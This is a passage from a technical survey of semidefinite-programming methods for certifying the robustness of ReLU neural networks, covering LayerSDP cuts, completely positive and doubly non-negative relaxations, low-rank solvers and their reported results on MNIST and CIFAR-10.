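Splitting the matrix does not change the bound, so the improvement from the standard relaxation to LayerSDP should come from the triangle cuts. On the network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, which was not trained for verification, the share of images certified rose from 52% to 75%. The triangle relaxation alone certified only 21%, so the semidefinite condition and the triangle cuts evidently exclude different errors.

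The products of bounds added another 15 points on that network and 35 on the one with eight hidden layers. The 35-point figure is less certain because the 2022 paper lists ε = 0.015 for the deeper network, while the other two papers used 0.026. The 0.015 may be a misprint, since the paper says it used the same values as earlier work and copies the attack limit from Batten and colleagues. If the value is correct, the smaller perturbation explains part of the improvement.

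A second comparison in the same paper is less prone to this problem. With intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, LayerSDP certified 22% of images on the deeper network, and adding the products raised this to 56%. The results in the table used tighter bounds from symbolic interval propagation, which tracks how each neuron depends linearly on the input. For the network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, these bounds raised the share of images certified from 60% to 75% for LayerSDP and from 82% to 90% for the version with products. Better intermediate bounds therefore still helped after the cuts were added, but by less than the cuts did.

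The 2023 paper claims that its iterative scheme gives a provably tighter result than the 2022 method, but this requires adding the products of bounds. In the experiments, which omitted these products, the scheme certified fewer images than the 2022 method on the networks with five and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons. This agrees with the two examples above, where the products help a neuron with several inputs, while the zero-variance constraint may have no effect if errors cancel in the margin.

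Some competing methods did better on the network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons. kPoly and OptC2V, two linear methods that consider several neurons or inputs together, certified 37% and 38%, slightly more than LayerSDP. β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, certified 69% when Lan and colleagues ran it in 2023, compared with 47% for their iterative scheme.

### Larger networks and running times

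Lan and colleagues also tested two networks with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which other researchers had trained to have tight bounds. The abstract of the 2022 paper highlights an increase in the certification rate on one of them at ε = 0.1, from 0% with the triangle relaxation and interval bounds to 82%. The same table lists 80% for interval propagation alone, a figure taken from earlier work. When Lan and colleagues ran interval propagation themselves in 2023, it certified only 10%. Until someone explains this difference, the result is weak evidence that large networks need semidefinite cuts.

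In the 2023 results on that network, the iterative scheme certified 86% of images, compared with 83% for LayerSDP and an attack limit of 89%. On the other large network, tested at ε = 0.3, it raised the share from 28% to 33%, with a limit of 34%. The 2022 method had certified 82% and 26% on these two networks, but it used looser intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, so the comparison does not show which method is tighter. The standard relaxation verified no images on either network. The only test outside MNIST used a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs. At ε = 2/255, LayerSDP certified 17% of images and the iterative scheme 18%, with a limit of 20%.

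On the network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the 2023 paper reports 6,760 seconds per image for the standard relaxation, 1,414 for LayerSDP and 3,749 for the iterative scheme. The iterative scheme first solves LayerSDP and continues only if the result is inconclusive, so it averaged half an iteration per image. In the 2022 experiments, the products of bounds increased the time on this network from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds. Both ways of tightening LayerSDP took around an hour per image, which was still less than the standard relaxation.

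Splitting the matrix accounts for only part of the speedup. On a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained for the linear programming bound, Batten and colleagues reduced the time from 2,453 seconds to 12. This network has only one pair of neighbouring layers, so the matrix could not be split. The improvement must come from removing inactive neurons and from a more efficient formulation for the solver.

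### Later use of the cuts

In 2023, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio added secant cuts to the LayerSDP relaxation and combined it with branching in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*. In 2025, Ueda and colleagues measured how much tightness their easier-to-solve relaxations lost compared with LayerSDP. Removing the intermediate bounds reduced tightness only a little, while relaxing the ReLU constraints reduced it much more.

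*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) combines the layer-based matrices, the triangle cuts, the removal of stable neurons and the RLT cuts in one verifier. It also groups the wrong classes together. The earlier methods solve a separate problem for each class, up to nine per MNIST image, so every added cut increases the computation for all nine. With that approach, the 2026 experiments could include only 10% of the RLT cuts. Grouping the classes made it possible to include all of them on the network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, but only 60% when the layers had 200 neurons.

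## Replacing the semidefinite cone by a tighter one

The methods so far push the relaxed solution towards a rank-one matrix. Robin Brown and three co-authors argued in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) that this is unnecessary. They replaced positive semidefiniteness with a stronger condition under which a matrix of any rank gives the exact worst margin. That condition is too hard to enforce directly, but it has a tractable approximation, which also covers the product of bounds that Lan and colleagues discarded.

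### Averages of true runs

Each lifted matrix that comes from an actual run of the network has rank one. The convex hull of these matrices contains all their weighted averages, most of which have higher rank.

The margin has the same maximum over the hull as over the original set. The hull contains the original matrices, so its maximum is at least as high. It is no higher because the margin is linear in P, which means that an average of matrices from true runs never has a larger margin than the best of them.

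A relaxation is therefore exact if its feasible set is this hull. The standard SDP relaxation is loose because its feasible set also contains matrices outside the hull, such as the relaxed solution with x = 0.5, z = 1.25, X = 4 and Y = Z = 2.5.

One product is enough to exclude that solution. On every true run, x + 1 and z − x are both non-negative, so (x + 1)(z − x) ≥ 0. Lifted, this reads

Y + z − X − x ≥ 0,

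and it holds for every average of true runs too. At the relaxed solution the left side is 2.5 + 1.25 − 4 − 0.5 = −0.75. The two random draws that represent this solution, roughly (x, z) = (2.44, 2.22) and (−1.44, 0.28), explain the negative value. In the first, z − x is negative, and in the second, x + 1 is. Positive semidefiniteness allows any draws with the right averages, so the remedy is to require that quantities like these be non-negative in every draw.

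### The completely positive program

Brown and colleagues first rewrite the network so that every variable is non-negative and every linear constraint is an equation. They split each neuron's weighted sum s into a positive part z⁺ = max(s, 0), which is the activation, and a negative part z⁻ = z⁺ − s. A sum of 2 becomes (2, 0) and a sum of −2 becomes (0, 2). The ReLU is then described by

s = z⁺ − z⁻, z⁺ ≥ 0, z⁻ ≥ 0 and z⁺z⁻ = 0.

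They split the inputs in the same way and turn each inequality on the inputs into an equation with a slack variable, which measures the distance to the limit. For example, x ≤ 3 becomes x + t = 3 with t ≥ 0.

Let w now collect all these variables, and let M again be the block of P that stands for their products. The program maximises the margin subject to four conditions:

- aᵀw = b for every linear equation,
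- aᵀMa = b² for the same equations,
- P[z⁺z⁻] = 0 for every neuron, and
- P is completely positive.

The matrix P is completely positive when it equals VVᵀ for some matrix V with no negative entries. We can write each column of V as (ξ, y), where ξ is the first entry and y is the rest. When ξ is positive, we can treat y/ξ as a value that w takes with probability ξ². These probabilities add up to 1 because their sum is the top-left entry of P, which is 1.

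The first two conditions give aᵀw a mean of b and a mean square of b², so its variance is zero and the equation holds in every draw. The third condition makes the average of z⁺z⁻ zero. Since no draw has a negative entry, z⁺z⁻ is never negative, so it must be zero in every draw. Every draw therefore satisfies all the equations of the network and is a true run, so P is an average of true runs.

Columns with ξ = 0 have probability zero, so their only possible effect is to add to M. They satisfy aᵀy = 0 for every equation and z⁺z⁻ = 0 for every neuron. If the input set is bounded, these conditions force the input entries to be zero, then the first-layer entries, and so on through the network, so these columns add nothing to M.

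The feasible set is thus exactly the hull, and the program returns the true worst margin. This requires a feed-forward ReLU network, a linear margin and a bounded input set defined by linear inequalities. The optimal matrix may have any rank, so its first row may contain an average of several worst inputs.

Brown and colleagues derive the result from a general theorem in *On the copositive representation of binary and continuous nonconvex quadratic programs* (Burer, 2008). Burer proved that a completely positive program can represent any problem with a quadratic objective, linear constraints and binary variables. He extended this to conditions such as z⁺z⁻ = 0, provided that the linear constraints bound the variables involved. The network's equations do not bound z⁺ and z⁻, because adding the same amount to both leaves s unchanged. Brown and colleagues point out that propagating the input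 limits forward gives bounds on every neuron, which a verifier could add as constraints. The direct argument above does not need these constraints.

### Where the difficulty went

The completely positive program is convex, yet it solves an NP-hard problem exactly. Convex problems are usually tractable because an algorithm can test whether a point is feasible and, if not, find a linear inequality that excludes it. Here the test is hard because deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is itself NP-hard, as Hou, Tang and Toh (2025) note in *A low-rank augmented Lagrangian method for doubly nonnegative relaxations*.

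Burer describes the reformulation as packaging the difficulty inside the cone. (A cone is a set that contains every non-negative multiple of its members. The positive semidefinite matrices form one, as do the completely positive matrices.) A mixed-integer program is equally hard in the worst case, but its difficulty lies in choosing between the two states of each neuron. The conic version has the advantage that all its other constraints are linear and exact, so any approximation of the cone gives a relaxation of the whole problem.

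### The doubly non-negative relaxation

If P = VVᵀ and V has no negative entry, then P is positive semidefinite and has no negative entry itself. Both properties are easy to check. The doubly non-negative relaxation keeps the linear conditions of the completely positive program and requires only these two properties of P. The three cones are nested:

completely positive ⊆ doubly non-negative ⊆ positive semidefinite.

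If the linear constraints stay the same, a larger cone cannot lower the maximum. The completely positive program gives the true worst margin, the doubly non-negative relaxation gives an upper bound on it, and positive semidefiniteness alone gives an upper bound that is no better and often worse. To guarantee an improvement on the standard relaxation of a deep network, the verifier must also include any hidden-layer bounds that the standard relaxation uses.

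The new requirement is equivalent to a large collection of linear cuts. Each linear inequality has a variable that measures its slack, and the product of two slacks is an entry of P, so requiring that entry to be non-negative enforces the product of the two inequalities. So multiplying the inequalities by hand adds nothing once each has its slack variable and its pair of equations, as Brown and colleagues prove. The cuts of Lan and colleagues are of this kind, as is the one they discarded, (zⱼ − sⱼ)(z_k − s_k) ≥ 0, which is the entry for the negative parts of two neurons.

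In the running example, the single product (x + 1)(z − x) closes the gap. Whenever z² = xz,

0.75 − (z − 0.75x) = (1/16)(x + 1)(3 − x) + ½(x + 1)(z − x) + (1/16)(3x + 3 − 4z)².

The lifted form of each term on the right is non-negative, the first by the box constraint, the second by the new product constraint, and the third because it is a square and P ⪰ 0. The objective therefore cannot exceed 0.75. The same identity implies the chord of the triangle relaxation, z ≤ 0.75(x + 1), so the verifier does not have to add the chord separately.

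*A Unified View* also gives an example of a small network, with two inputs and three hidden layers, for which the relaxation is exact up to solver error even though its solution has rank four. The four draws are the corners of the input square, and all four are worst inputs. This relaxation would not be tight under Zhang's strict 2020 definition, so Brown and colleagues propose calling a relaxation tight whenever its gap is zero.

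A 2022 study compared the tighter relaxation with earlier ones on 100 random networks, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. Its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than those of LayerSDP, DeepSDP and the standard relaxation. It was often exact, while the standard relaxation never was. Removing the requirement that products be non-negative made the bounds useless.

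### What the relaxation still allows

Brandts and Křížek (2016) recall in *Factorization of CP-rank-3 Completely Positive Matrices* that every doubly non-negative matrix with up to four rows is completely positive, but that some larger ones are not. Even for one neuron with two inputs, the matrix has more than four rows once the slack variables are included.

The neuron from the previous section has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and output z = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), so the true maximum of z − x₂ is 0. The standard relaxation gives 0.21, and adding the cut z(1 − x₁) ≥ 0 reduces this to 0.125. The doubly non-negative relaxation gives (2 − √2)/8, or about 0.073. The further improvement comes from requiring the product of x₂ and the neuron's negative part to be non-negative.

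The optimal matrix has x₁ = 0.875, x₂ = 0.125 and z ≈ 0.198, and it satisfies every condition of the relaxation, so the remaining gap is not a numerical error. This matrix cannot be completely positive, because an average of true runs would score at most 0.

The one-neuron problem also gives a bound for the example with z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Since x₁ is at most 1, the true activations satisfy z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding these gives the true maximum of 2. Each inequality is a rescaled version of the one-neuron problem, and the doubly non-negative relaxation can violate it by at most 0.146. Its bound on z₁ + z₂ is therefore at most 2.29, compared with 2.41 for the standard relaxation. The bound is still above 2, because a doubly non-negative matrix with x₁ = 0.99, x₂ = −0.99, z₁ = 0.035 and z₂ = 1.98 is feasible and gives z₁ + z₂ = 2.015.

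Parrilo's hierarchy of cones lies between the doubly non-negative cone and the completely positive cone, and approaches the completely positive cone. A semidefinite program can represent each cone in the hierarchy, but the programs quickly grow in size.

The doubly non-negative relaxation already requires a lot of computation. For the 2018 network with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, the standard lifted matrix has 1,135 rows. Splitting the inputs, neurons and ten outputs, and adding two slacks per input, increases this to 3,857 rows, with about 7.4 million distinct entries that must all be non-negative. Hou and colleagues estimate that one interior-point step for such problems takes on the order of n⁶ operations for n rows, because the number of constraints grows with n².

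### Factorising with two columns

In August 2026, Hanna Zhang, Alan Papalia and two colleagues proposed a way to search for the optimum with less computation. *(DNN)²* applies low-rank factorisation, which researchers had already used on the standard relaxation, to the doubly non-negative one. The method writes P = YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and optimises over Y. This makes P positive semidefinite, and the number of unknowns grows with n instead of n². Y must still be constrained so that every entry of P is non-negative.

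However, the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, whose value might not bound the true worst margin.

When Y has two columns, this danger is greater than the word "relaxation" suggests. Brandts and Křížek observe that every doubly non-negative matrix of rank two is completely positive. Each row of Y is a vector in the plane, and two vectors with a non-negative inner product are at most 90 degrees apart. If every pair satisfies this, all the vectors fit within a quarter of the plane. Rotating that quarter onto the positive quadrant makes every entry of Y non-negative and leaves P unchanged.

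By the argument for the completely positive program, every feasible rank-two matrix is an average of at most two true runs, so its margin cannot exceed the true worst margin. The two-column problem is an exact but non-convex version of verification, and its local optima underestimate the worst margin. A verifier that used such a value as an upper bound could declare an unsafe network safe. The value is a proven upper bound only if a separate check shows that no feasible doubly non-negative matrix of any rank has a larger margin.

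### Multipliers and the eigenvalue search

The identity for the running example is a proof of the required kind. In it, the difference between the claimed bound and the objective equals a weighted sum of constraints plus a remainder. The weights are multipliers like those in the cut-generating program, except that the multiplier of an equation may be negative. The remainder is a quadratic expression with a symmetric matrix S, and the proof works if S is positive semidefinite. Here the remainder is the square (1/16)(3x + 3 − 4z)², so S is positive semidefinite.

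A proof that a candidate P = YYᵀ is optimal requires the difference to be zero at P, which means that SY = 0 and any inequality holding strictly at P has a zero multiplier. For the standard relaxation, these conditions usually determine the multipliers uniquely. The verifier can then find them by solving a linear system, form S and check its smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is negative, the candidate is not optimal.

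For the doubly non-negative relaxation, the multipliers are not unique. The objective of the running example reaches 0.75 at x = 3 and z = 3, and the identity above proves that this run is optimal. But one can also write

0.75 − (z − 0.75x) = ¼(3 − x) − ⅓z(z − x) + ⅓(z − x)(z − 3).

Here the multipliers are ¼ for the inequality 3 − x ≥ 0 and −⅓ for the ReLU equation. They satisfy all the conditions at x = 3, but the remainder ⅓(z − x)(z − 3) is negative at x = 0 and z = 1, so its matrix is not positive semidefinite. A solver that returned these multipliers would fail to prove that the candidate is optimal, even though it is.

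Different combinations of multipliers can balance the same objective because so many constraints hold with equality at once. For a network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, P has 31 rows by Brown and colleagues' count of variables, so Y has about 60 unknowns. On a true run, at least one part of every hidden neuron is zero, and each zero makes a whole row of products zero. More than 200 non-negativity constraints then hold with equality, and they cannot all be independent in a space of about 60 dimensions.

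Zhang and colleagues therefore search over all the valid multipliers, which they collect in a vector μ:

- maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S(μ)
- subject to S(μ)Y = 0,
- a zero multiplier for every inequality that is not an equality at the candidate, and
- multipliers of the correct sign.

This problem is convex because S depends linearly on μ and the smallest eigenvalue is a concave function of S. The search can stop as soon as it finds a μ for which the smallest eigenvalue is at least zero, because S is then positive semidefinite and the candidate is a global optimum of the relaxation. In exact arithmetic the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed zero, since SY = 0 gives S a zero eigenvalue. Numerical solvers satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Zhang and colleagues allow small errors in the first two, based on the errors in the solver's multipliers.

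When the search succeeds with a two-column candidate, it proves both that the candidate is optimal and that the relaxation has no gap. The true worst margin is at least the two-column value and at most the optimum of the relaxation, so when these two values are equal, the bound is exact up to numerical error.

### What a failed search means

The candidate may be a local optimum, in which case a better starting point could help. But if the relaxation has a gap, no two-column candidate can pass, not even the true worst input. In the one-neuron example with a bound of 0.073, every two-column matrix scores at most 0. Proving the relaxation's optimum would then require a matrix of rank three or more.

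Zhang and colleagues state that a negative maximum proves the candidate is not optimal for the relaxation, provided that the relaxation satisfies a suitable regularity condition. Their example is Slater's condition, which requires a feasible matrix that is strictly positive definite. The usual form of this relaxation has no such matrix. For each linear equation, Hou and colleagues multiply P on both sides by the vector (−b, a), which gives

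b² − 2b·aᵀw + aᵀMa = b² − 2b² + b² = 0.

A positive definite matrix would give a positive number. Burer had already noted that his completely positive program and all its semidefinite relaxations fail Slater's condition. Without that condition, an optimal candidate may have no valid multipliers, so finding none is conclusive only if some other regularity condition holds.

Hou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by replacing aᵀMa = b² with the equations Ma = bw, which look stronger but have the same solutions. In factorised form, these equations become a simple linear condition on Y. The new form can have an interior for problems without binary variables or conditions like z⁺z⁻ = 0. Neural networks do have conditions like z⁺z⁻ = 0, so the result does not establish an interior for verification problems.

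A failed search can still give a usable bound. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is −η, the remainder is at least −η times the trace of P. The worst margin is then at most the candidate's value plus η times the largest trace of P over true runs. Interval bounds on the neurons limit that trace. Zhang and colleagues do not use this correction, but for small η it could be enough to certify an input.

### Results on random networks

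Zhang and colleagues repeated Brown and colleagues' test on 100 networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1 and let each input range from −1 to 0.1. They computed the true optimum with a mixed-integer solver. The two-column method started from the run at the midpoint of the input box.

The two-column value reportedly matched the mixed-integer value in 95% of instances, and the eigenvalue search confirmed each match. The standard relaxation left large gaps. In the other 5%, the two-column value can only err by making the network look safer than it is, so it matters that the eigenvalue search never certified a suboptimal solution.

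They then tested 100 random networks at each setting, varying either the width of a single hidden layer or the number of four-neuron hidden layers. The standard relaxation became looser as the networks grew. The two-column method stayed within 10⁻⁴ of the mixed-integer value in most instances and reached the optimum of the doubly non-negative relaxation in 84% to 100% of instances, depending on the setting. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

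In 0.075% of queries, the method matched the mixed-integer value but the search did not confirm it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the search running out of time. A gap in the relaxation would produce the same result, because a two-column solution can equal the true optimum even when the relaxation's optimum is higher.

The 95% figure thus measures how often a local solver found the true worst case. The confirmed cases and the comparison with the full relaxation are strong evidence for the cone itself on these networks, but the networks are very small and untrained. A network with ten hidden neurons has at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive neurons, so it is easy to verify exactly. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is often exact for larger, trained networks.

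The timing test used a different set of networks, with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs. All weights were one, all biases were zero, and the input set contained a single point. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth in solve time as cubic for the full relaxation and linear for the two-column method. The two-column method was slower on the smallest networks. At k = 11 (121 hidden neurons), the interior-point solver ran out of memory.

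These times do not include the proof. The eigenvalue search is a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the original one, and Zhang and colleagues also solved it with an interior-point method. The test allows only one input, which leaves nothing to maximise over, so it measures the effect of size but not the difficulty of finding a worst case. They say that a method that scales from start to finish still needs a faster search for multipliers and a procedure for adding columns when two are not enough.

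Hou and colleagues have built such a procedure for general quadratic programs. Their solver, RNNAL, keeps the linear equations exact, penalises negative entries, and adds columns to escape points that are not optimal. It also recovers the multipliers needed for a proof, and they prove that it converges to a global optimum. They report that earlier solvers work well up to about 2,000 rows but have difficulty from about 3,000. The 2018 digit classifier would need 3,857 rows.

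## Keeping the standard relaxation and making it cheaper

The methods so far add constraints to the standard SDP relaxation, which usually makes a computationally demanding problem more demanding. Other researchers keep the relaxation and look for a way to solve it with fewer computational resources. They argue that its bounds are often tight enough, especially with good intermediate bounds, and that the main obstacle is the interior-point solver, whose memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) puts the requirement at about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations.

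A first-order method and a low-rank method solve the standard relaxation itself. Three newer methods change it, either by keeping only part of the semidefinite condition to run faster or by using the time saved to add cuts.

### A valid bound from any multipliers

Dathathri and colleagues work with the dual of the relaxation, whose unknowns are multipliers, one for each constraint. They write each inequality so that some expression is non-negative on every true run, multiply that expression by its non-negative multiplier, and add the result to the margin. On true runs the sum is at least as large as the margin, so any upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the worst margin. The bound is valid for every choice of multipliers, though a bad choice makes it loose.

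In the running example, x lies between −1 and 3, z = max(x, 0), and the objective is z − 0.75x. Add 0.1 times (x + 1)(3 − x), which is never negative on a true run, and subtract 0.4 times z(z − x), which is always zero. The sum simplifies to

0.3 − 0.05x − 0.5(x − 2z) − 0.1(x − 2z)².

The last two terms together are at most 0.625, and −0.05x is at most 0.05, so the objective is at most 0.975. With multipliers of 1/8 and 1/2, the sum is 0.875 − (1/8)(2 + x − 2z)², which gives a bound of 0.875. This is the maximum of the standard relaxation, so no other multipliers can give a lower one. But if the margin were z − 0.75x − 1, the bound of 0.975 would already be enough for a proof, and the verifier could stop there.

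For a whole network, the sum is a quadratic function c(λ) + ½vᵀM(λ)v, where λ contains the multipliers, v is the vector of the constant 1, the inputs and the activations, and M(λ) is a symmetric matrix. Finding its exact maximum is hard in general, so Dathathri and colleagues use an eigenvalue to limit it. They first use the intermediate bounds to rescale every input and activation to lie between −1 and 1. They then choose a further non-negative number κᵢ for each entry of v and let η be the largest eigenvalue of M(λ) − diag(κ), or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Since no entry of v has a square above 1,

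½vᵀMv = ½Σκᵢvᵢ² + ½vᵀ(M − diag(κ))v ≤ ½Σ(κᵢ + η).

The bound is therefore c(λ) + ½Σ(κᵢ + η), and the solver only has to keep λ and κ non-negative. An interior-point method would also have to keep the matrix diag(κ) − M(λ) positive semidefinite, whereas here any violation of that condition is added to the bound through η.

Dathathri and colleagues prove that the smallest bound of this form equals the maximum of the standard relaxation when both use the same constraints. So the method solves the standard relaxation exactly if it runs to convergence, and gives a weaker bound if it stops early.

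### Why the memory falls

The matrix M(λ) for 10,000 activations has about 100 million entries, but the solver never stores it. The solver finds the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only matrix-vector products. Each product is a combination of first and second derivatives of the quadratic function above. Because that function consists of passes through the network's layers and operations on single neurons, standard machine-learning software can compute each product in about the time of a few forward and backward passes. The solver stores only the multipliers and a few vectors, so its memory use grows linearly with the number of activations.

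Each iteration works as follows.

1. Use Lanczos to find the eigenvector that belongs to the largest eigenvalue of M(λ) − diag(κ).
2. Hold this eigenvector fixed and differentiate the bound with respect to λ and κ.
3. Take a step that lowers the bound, and replace any negative multiplier with zero.

This is a first-order method because it uses only first derivatives of the bound. It needs many more iterations than an interior-point method, but each one takes little computation and runs well on a graphics processor.

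Lanczos may slightly underestimate the largest eigenvalue, which would make the bound too low. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the reported bound with an exact eigenvalue decomposition. On a large convolutional network this takes about five minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for Lanczos. The exact decomposition also requires storing the full matrix, which takes about 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 activations in double precision, so the linear memory figure applies only to the search.

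The bound is sensitive to small errors in large networks because it counts η once for every entry of v. With 10,000 activations, a leftover eigenvalue of 0.0001 raises the bound by 0.5.

### Results of the first-order method

Dathathri and colleagues tested networks not trained to be easy to verify, on 500 test images each. The allowed perturbations formed a box around each image, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and ε = 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

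| Network, 2020 | Activations | Attack limit | First-order method | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | about 1,000 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | about 10,000 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | about 10,000 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | about 20,000 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The first row is the network with three hidden layers on which Raghunathan and colleagues had certified 82% of images in 2018. The improvement comes from the intermediate bounds, which Dathathri and colleagues computed with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. It cannot be due to the solver, because on a small sample of matching problems the solver's bounds were slightly worse than those of an interior-point solver. The result is good evidence that the standard relaxation can be nearly sufficient on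 a small network.

The evidence is weaker for larger networks. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the method failed to certify almost half of the images that survived the attack, and in preliminary tests the shortfall grew with network size. Either the relaxation is loose on these networks or the solver stops too far from the optimum. Solving the same problems with an interior-point method could distinguish the two explanations, but it would need too much memory. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that further scaling requires a better formulation or a better optimiser.

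The method took up to 15 minutes per problem on fully connected networks and up to three hours on convolutional ones, although it finished most problems sooner.

The method also works for properties that are not linear in the network's outputs. Dathathri and colleagues verified a variational autoencoder's decoder, the network that rebuilds an image from a short numerical code, by checking whether small changes to the code could push the squared error of the rebuilt image above a threshold. Squared error is linear in the entries of the lifted matrix, so the relaxation can use it directly, while a linear program would have to approximate it first. The method certified half of the test images for changes of about 0.5 standard deviations of the code, while interval arithmetic certified half only for changes of about 0.01.

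### Solving the relaxation with a few columns

In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) reduce the number of unknowns with the low-rank factorization P = UUᵀ, where U has one row for each entry of v and only r columns. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has 985 rows and 485,605 distinct entries. With r = 10 and the first row fixed, U has 9,840 unknowns.

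The small rank here has a different purpose from the rank-one condition. With one column, the problem is exact verification. As the number of columns r grows, the maximum rises from the true worst margin towards the maximum of the standard relaxation, which it reaches once r is at least the rank of some relaxed solution. In the running example, one column gives 0.75 and two columns give 0.875. Using few columns reduces the computation needed to solve the relaxation but does not narrow the gap.

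For each wrong class, the method works as follows.

1. Choose a small r of at least 2. Start from the worst input that an attack finds, and add small random numbers in the extra columns.
2. Run a general-purpose nonlinear solver until it reaches a local optimum. The solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint.
3. Replace negative multipliers of inequalities with zero and use the multipliers to form a matrix S, which must be positive semidefinite if the candidate is optimal. Compute its smallest eigenvalue, −η. If η is close to zero, report the bound that the multipliers give, plus η times an upper limit on the trace of P.
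4. If η is too large, add a column to U, move a short distance in the direction given by the eigenvector for −η, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is necessary because a local optimum of the factorised problem may lie below the true worst margin. The two-column method for the doubly non-negative relaxation has the same problem. Step 4 lets the solver escape such a local maximum by adding a column, which provides a direction in which the margin increases while the constraints still hold.

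Chiu and Zhang state that their non-convex relaxation is always at least as tight as the standard one. That is true of the maximum over matrices of rank r, but the verifier reports a dual bound, and the dual is the same for every r as for the standard relaxation. The certified bound therefore cannot be lower than the standard relaxation's maximum. When η is close to zero, the method solves the standard relaxation almost exactly.

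### How many columns are enough

In Chiu and Zhang's experience, at most ten columns were enough to reduce the difference between the factorised optimum and the dual bound to about 10⁻⁸. A guarantee can require on the order of √n columns, where n is the number of inputs and neurons, even if the relaxed solution has a much lower rank. Counterexamples exist for ranks only slightly below this threshold. With √n columns, U has about n^1.5 unknowns, which loses much of the advantage over the full matrix. Zhang used two columns in his 2020 tests, without a guarantee.

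The guarantee also requires that, at the solution, each neuron's weighted sum is non-zero in the first column of U and in at least one other column. Chiu and Zhang call this condition mild and compare it to the assumption that training does not get stuck at the corner of a ReLU. But a rank-one solution is zero outside the first column, so the condition fails whenever the relaxation is tight.

The check in step 3 can fail even when the candidate is optimal. For example, let x lie between −1 and 3 and maximise z alone. The relaxation is tight, and its solution is x = z = 3. At that point the inequality z ≥ x and the equation z(z − x) = 0 restrict z in the same way, so the solver can shift weight from one multiplier to the other. Any non-negative multiplier for z ≥ x satisfies the conditions for a local optimum, but S is positive semidefinite only if that multiplier is at most 2. With a larger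 one, the check would fail. The small random numbers in step 1 start the solver away from such points, and the experiments suggest that the problem is not serious in practice.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

Chiu and Zhang tested networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images. The table gives the number of images certified for the network trained on adversarial examples. Both the triangle relaxation and the second version of the low-rank method used intermediate bounds computed with a linear program for each neuron.

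| Perturbation, 2023 | Attack limit | Low-rank, no intermediate bounds | Low-rank, with intermediate bounds | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, radius 1.0 | 774 | 757 | 762 | 209 |
| Ball, radius 1.5 | 471 | 392 | 411 | 11 |
| Box, ε = 0.1 | 831 | 760 | 791 | 314 |
| Box, ε = 0.15 | 626 | 366 | 484 | 11 |

For the smaller ball, at most 12 of the 1,000 images were robust but not certified by the version with intermediate bounds. That version averaged 47 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 8 seconds for the triangle relaxation. The advantage was smaller for boxes, where α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on branching, certified at least as many images in much less time.

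These results also bear on the dispute over intermediate bounds. The bounds made little difference for the adversarially trained network and small balls, but on a normally trained network with a ball of radius 0.7 they raised the number certified from 187 to 381, where at most 485 could be certified. In tests with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, the version without intermediate bounds became loose at six layers and was looser than the triangle relaxation at nine. The version with them was much tighter than the triangle relaxation at every depth. At least for networks of this width, a solver that takes little compute is not enough without good intermediate bounds.

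### Putting the ball into bound propagation

Chiu and colleagues used the low-rank method to solve the semidefinite relaxation in their 2025 tests. They describe its running time as roughly cubic in the size of the network and consider semidefinite solvers impractical above about 10,000 neurons. Their method, SDP-CROWN, keeps only enough of the semidefinite relaxation to improve bound propagation. They designed it for perturbations of limited Euclidean length (the ℓ₂ norm), where the allowed inputs form a ball.

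Bound propagation replaces a weighted sum of activations, Σcᵢ max(xᵢ, 0), with a linear upper bound Σgᵢxᵢ + h. The usual method encloses the ball in a box and chooses h so that the bound holds throughout the box. SDP-CROWN can keep the slopes gᵢ and choose an h that has to hold only in the ball. For a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, it uses

h = ½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + (1/λ)Σφᵢ²], where φᵢ = max(cᵢ − gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, 0).

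The bound holds for any positive λ, which is another multiplier, for the ball constraint. To derive the formula, we split each xᵢ into a positive part and a negative part, at least one of which is zero. We then subtract the linear function Σgᵢxᵢ from the weighted sum and add λ/2 times the slack in the ball constraint. The result separates into one term per neuron. Each term is a downward parabola in whichever part is non-zero, and its maximum is φᵢ²/(2λ).

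The underlying semidefinite relaxation has a three-by-three matrix for each neuron, which covers the constant 1 and the two parts of xᵢ. It contains no products of different neurons. Neurons interact only through the ball constraint, which limits the sum of their squares, so a large value for one neuron lowers the limit on the others. For 100 neurons with all cᵢ equal to 1 and a ball of radius 1 around zero, the ball constraint reduces h from 50 to 5.

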